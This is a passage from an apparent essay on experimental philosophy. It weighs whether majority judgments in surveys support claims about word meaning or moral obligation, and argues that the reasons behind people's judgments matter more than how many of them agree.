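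Ordinary usage is relevant to a claim about an ordinary word, but a 60 per cent majority is weak support for any claim about what all competent speakers mean. Kurthy and colleagues showed how easily a change of wording can reverse a much larger majority.

It is harder to infer what is right from what most people judge. A majority can be prejudiced or confused, and nobody would take a vote to settle whether the carer may start the treatment. But philosophers often treat their own reactions to cases as evidence, and it is not obvious why a few specialists' reactions should count if those of several hundred other people don't.

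One response is that philosophers never relied on intuitions as evidence, only on arguments. Ota (2021), in *Frankfurt-Style Cases and Moral Responsibility*, thinks this is literally false of Frankfurt's cases, but agrees that an intuitive judgment is easily defeated. Rosenthal (2014), in *Experimental Philosophy is useful*, considers what people in a philosophical dispute should do when they learn how others judge the relevant cases, and concludes that experiments are useful to philosophy, but "not in a specific way".

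Experiments seem most useful when they reveal why people make a judgment. If people say that Adams still ought to meet Brown because they blame him for staying at home, their answer gives us little reason to think he has an obligation he can't fulfil. If they excuse the last athlete only when she knows the result, they are following a distinction between knowledge and ability that a philosopher can defend on other grounds. In both cases, whether people have a good reason for their judgment matters more than how many of them agree.
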